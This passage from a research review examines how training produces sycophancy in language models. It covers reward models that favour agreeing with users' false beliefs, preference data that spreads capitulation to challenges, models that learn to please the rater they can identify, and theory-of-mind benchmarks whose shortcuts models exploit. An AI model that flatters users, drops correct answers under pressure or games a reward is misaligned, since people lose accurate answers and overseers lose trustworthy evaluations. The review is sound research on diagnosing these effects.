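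Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to Llama. A bigger limitation is that the users were simulated. Llama 3 8B Instruct played them in most settings, so the model was learning to please a copy of its own starting point, and real people may be harder to predict than that copy.

Williams and colleagues point out another difference from ordinary RLHF, where a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate it. It can learn what annotators like on average but can't target one of them. Training on users' own ratings removes this protection, because the conversation contains information about the rater.

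### Removing the preference for agreement

A reward can also favour agreement without anyone designing it to. Shapira and colleagues tested how often this happens, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored the replies with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

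They then sampled several replies from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more replies increased agreement on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. This form of reward ablation takes little compute because it doesn't update any weights. Clipping and exposure to prompts during training can't explain the result.

Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest correction that would stop reinforcement learning from increasing agreement with false beliefs. Let $A$ be 1 if a reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The corrected reward is

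$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - c(x)\,A(x,y), \qquad c(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

Here $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty for drift, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing and non-agreeing replies.

Suppose a model endorses the false belief 20% of the time, endorsement earns 1.0, correction earns 0.8, and $\beta = 0.2$. Then $m_1/m_0 = e^5/e^4 = e$, and the optimal model endorses the belief in

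$$\frac{0.2e}{0.2e + 0.8} \approx 40\%$$

of its replies. The correction is $c = 0.2 \log e = 0.2$, which cancels the reward gap and keeps the rate at 20%. It doesn't remove the sycophancy the model started with.

The corrected reward is a useful extra arm for attribution because it changes little else. If agreement still rises under it, the cause is probably something other than a direct reward for agreement on those prompts, such as a habit learned on other prompts. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the correction in training, and it needs a reliable detector of agreement. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

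Another arm could change who rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward will favour agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since that person may believe a mistaken claim in the prompt. Having independent raters score the same replies would test this.

### Preference data with no visible flattery

Deleting the examples that reward flattery can fail to remove an approval signal from preference data, as Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) show in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They measured how often OLMo 3 7B gave up a correct answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?", using 1,000 questions that every model in the study had first answered correctly. The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO.

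About half of the DPO data consisted of pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred reply and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model's reply was assumed to be better, so no human or AI judge compared the two. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to capitulate as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone gave a capitulation rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's replies were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

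This comparison is unusually clean because the two arms used the same prompts, replies and training objective, and differed only in the direction of preference. Across 15 more students trained on replies from different pairs of teachers, the log of the ratio between the teachers' capitulation rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' capitulation rates.

Hardly any of the data looked like capitulation. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and 11 included a user correcting a fact. Preferred replies agreed with the user's stance slightly less often than rejected ones did (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, that reply was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Removing up to 60,000 examples that a probe-based method flagged as suspicious didn't reduce capitulation. Random subsets of about 75,000 pairs produced the full effect, so the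 signal seems to be spread thinly across the data.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a related effect in another preference dataset. From 740,000 pairs, 25,000 were selected by how much an instruction to be sycophantic increased a teacher model's preference for the chosen reply. Pairs selected this way can look unrelated to sycophancy, but DPO on them made student models more sycophantic than DPO on a random subset did.

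Cleaning the visible content therefore does not create a valid "no approval" arm. The same problem affects attempts to trace sycophancy by scoring text. Yang and colleagues projected training data onto a sycophancy direction and found that the four highest-scoring datasets in each lineage were SFT datasets. But a score for how sycophantic the text looks can miss the signal that Blank and colleagues found, because that signal lies in the contrast between two replies.

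Their results also help explain why studies disagree about DPO. In the official Tülu 3 8B lineage, where an AI judge chose between replies from many models, both research groups found that the model gave in to challenges less often after DPO. Yang and colleagues also found that it agreed with users' opinions more often. But when Blank and colleagues rebuilt Tülu's preference data with the two Qwen models, the model gave in more than twice as often after DPO. So one can't assume that preference optimisation will have the same effect on another model.

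The contrast between preferred and rejected replies also matters, since SFT on the preferred replies alone produced less than half of DPO's increase in capitulation, while six other contrastive methods produced at least as much as DPO. Blank and colleagues trained only students with 7 to 8 billion parameters, tested only factual multiple-choice questions, and didn't test whether the students inferred anything about the user. A student could have learned a general tendency to revise its answers, which would raise capitulation without any human modelling.

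### Rewarding correct answers about minds

The experiments described so far either reward models for approval or pass on the effects of that reward. Researchers can also reward a model for correctly answering questions about beliefs and intentions, which encourages modelling characters without encouraging attempts to please anyone. Three studies did this with instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and reached different conclusions.

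In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven combinations of three datasets: Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. Its accuracy rose steeply on the datasets it had trained on but barely changed on OpenToM, which the researchers had held out. Suspiciously, a model trained on Hi-ToM questions about one, two or three nested beliefs scored higher on questions with four, which it had never seen, than on the simplest kind (94% against 73%).

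Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, used reinforcement learning to train models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on Hi-ToM-style questions and ExploreToM. Even the smallest model's accuracy rose from 24% to 86% on questions with four nested beliefs. But the models with up to 3 billion parameters mostly stopped reasoning in writing. The 1.5B model's replies became 88% shorter while its accuracy on Hi-ToM nearly doubled. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the answers often worked as well as reinforcement learning or better.

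Zhong and colleagues offer an explanation in their June 2026 study. They asked a language model to look for shortcuts in eight datasets, turned its suggestions into simple rules and tested them. On Hi-ToM, a rule based only on where the object was when the outermost character left the scene scored 95% overall and 99% on questions with three or four nested beliefs. A model that learned this rule would do best on the supposedly hardest questions, as Sarangi and Salam's did. Zhong and colleagues also found shortcuts in FANToM, ExploreToM and ToMi.

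| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Before | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarangi and Salam, 7B | Combinations of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM | OpenToM | 59% | 57–62% | Not tested |
| Lu and colleagues, 7B | Hi-ToM-style and ExploreToM | ToMi | 55% | 74% | 81% |
| Zhong and colleagues, 7B | OpenToM | ToMATO | 68% | 70% | 57% |

The choice of data explains most of the disagreement. Lu and colleagues saw their models generalise, but from one set of datasets with shortcuts to another set that also had them. Sarangi and Salam tested their models on a dataset that passed the audit, and the gains disappeared. Zhong and colleagues trained and tested on datasets that passed, and found that reinforcement learning beat SFT.

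It's less clear that reinforcement learning itself caused that advantage. On OpenToM, the 7B model scored 83% after SFT and 89% after reinforcement learning with written reasoning, but only 79% after reinforcement learning without it. The SFT model was trained on answers without example reasoning, at a twentieth of the learning rate. A fairer comparison would sample reasoning from the starting model, keep the samples that reach the right answer, and fine-tune on those with a well-chosen learning rate.

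These studies also need the random-reward and format-only arms. Even with step-by-step reasoning, Sarangi and Salam's starting model scored 27% on FANToM's two-option questions, where guessing would score 50%. If all its answers were readable, choosing the opposite option each time would have scored 73%. Much of the rise to over 90% could therefore come from correcting a consistent bias. Random rewards have raised scores in other Qwen2.5 models, though *Reasoning or Memorization?* found only marginal gains in an instruction-tuned one.

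### What can still differ between the arms

A learned reward still carries human influence after human ratings are removed. Developers usually build a reward model by training an already pretrained language model on comparisons. Pretraining on human text may make it favour polite or agreeable replies before it is trained on any ratings. If a model trained with this reward then becomes more agreeable, the cause could be the raters or the reward model's pretraining.

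The mathematical analysis by Shapira and colleagues traces the bias to the raters, but it assumes unlimited comparisons, which would make the reward model's starting point irrelevant. Their measurements of public reward models can't show whether the bias comes from the raters or from the reward model's pretraining. One could separate these sources by training reward models from each of two base models, some on real comparisons and others on shuffled ones, which carry no information about what people prefer. If a language model trained against a reward model built on shuffled comparisons still became more agreeable than one rewarded by coin flips, and this held over several shuffles, the reward model's pretraining would be the likely source.

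Models in different arms can also write replies of different lengths. A reward for approval might favour long replies, which have more room to comment on the user, while a reward for correct answers can make replies very short, as it did with Lu and colleagues' small models. Researchers should compare replies of similar length, or add an arm that rewards only length.

A change in entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities, is harder to see. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change entropy. Suppose training only makes a model more consistent, by squaring the probabilities of tailored and ordinary replies and rescaling them to add up to 1. A model that tailored 60% of its replies would then tailor 69%, and one that tailored 20% would tailor only 6%. Measuring entropy in every arm and testing at several sampling temperatures would help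 to detect such a change.

The arms can also move different distances from the starting model in the same number of updates, so researchers should again plot each behaviour against both distance and number of updates. GRPO, the algorithm that Lu and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues used, compares each reply's score with the scores of other replies to the same prompt. If correctness is rewarded and all the replies are correct, their scores are equal and the reward doesn't change the model. An arm that rewards correctness can therefore nearly stop learning once the tasks become easy, while an arm with random rewards keeps moving.

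Finally, each arm needs several training runs. If the behaviour's rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across seeds, three runs per arm give a 95% interval of about ±11 points for the difference between two arms. Sixteen runs per arm would narrow it to about ±4. Wen and colleagues checked that their results held across evaluators, but that doesn't establish whether they would hold across training runs.
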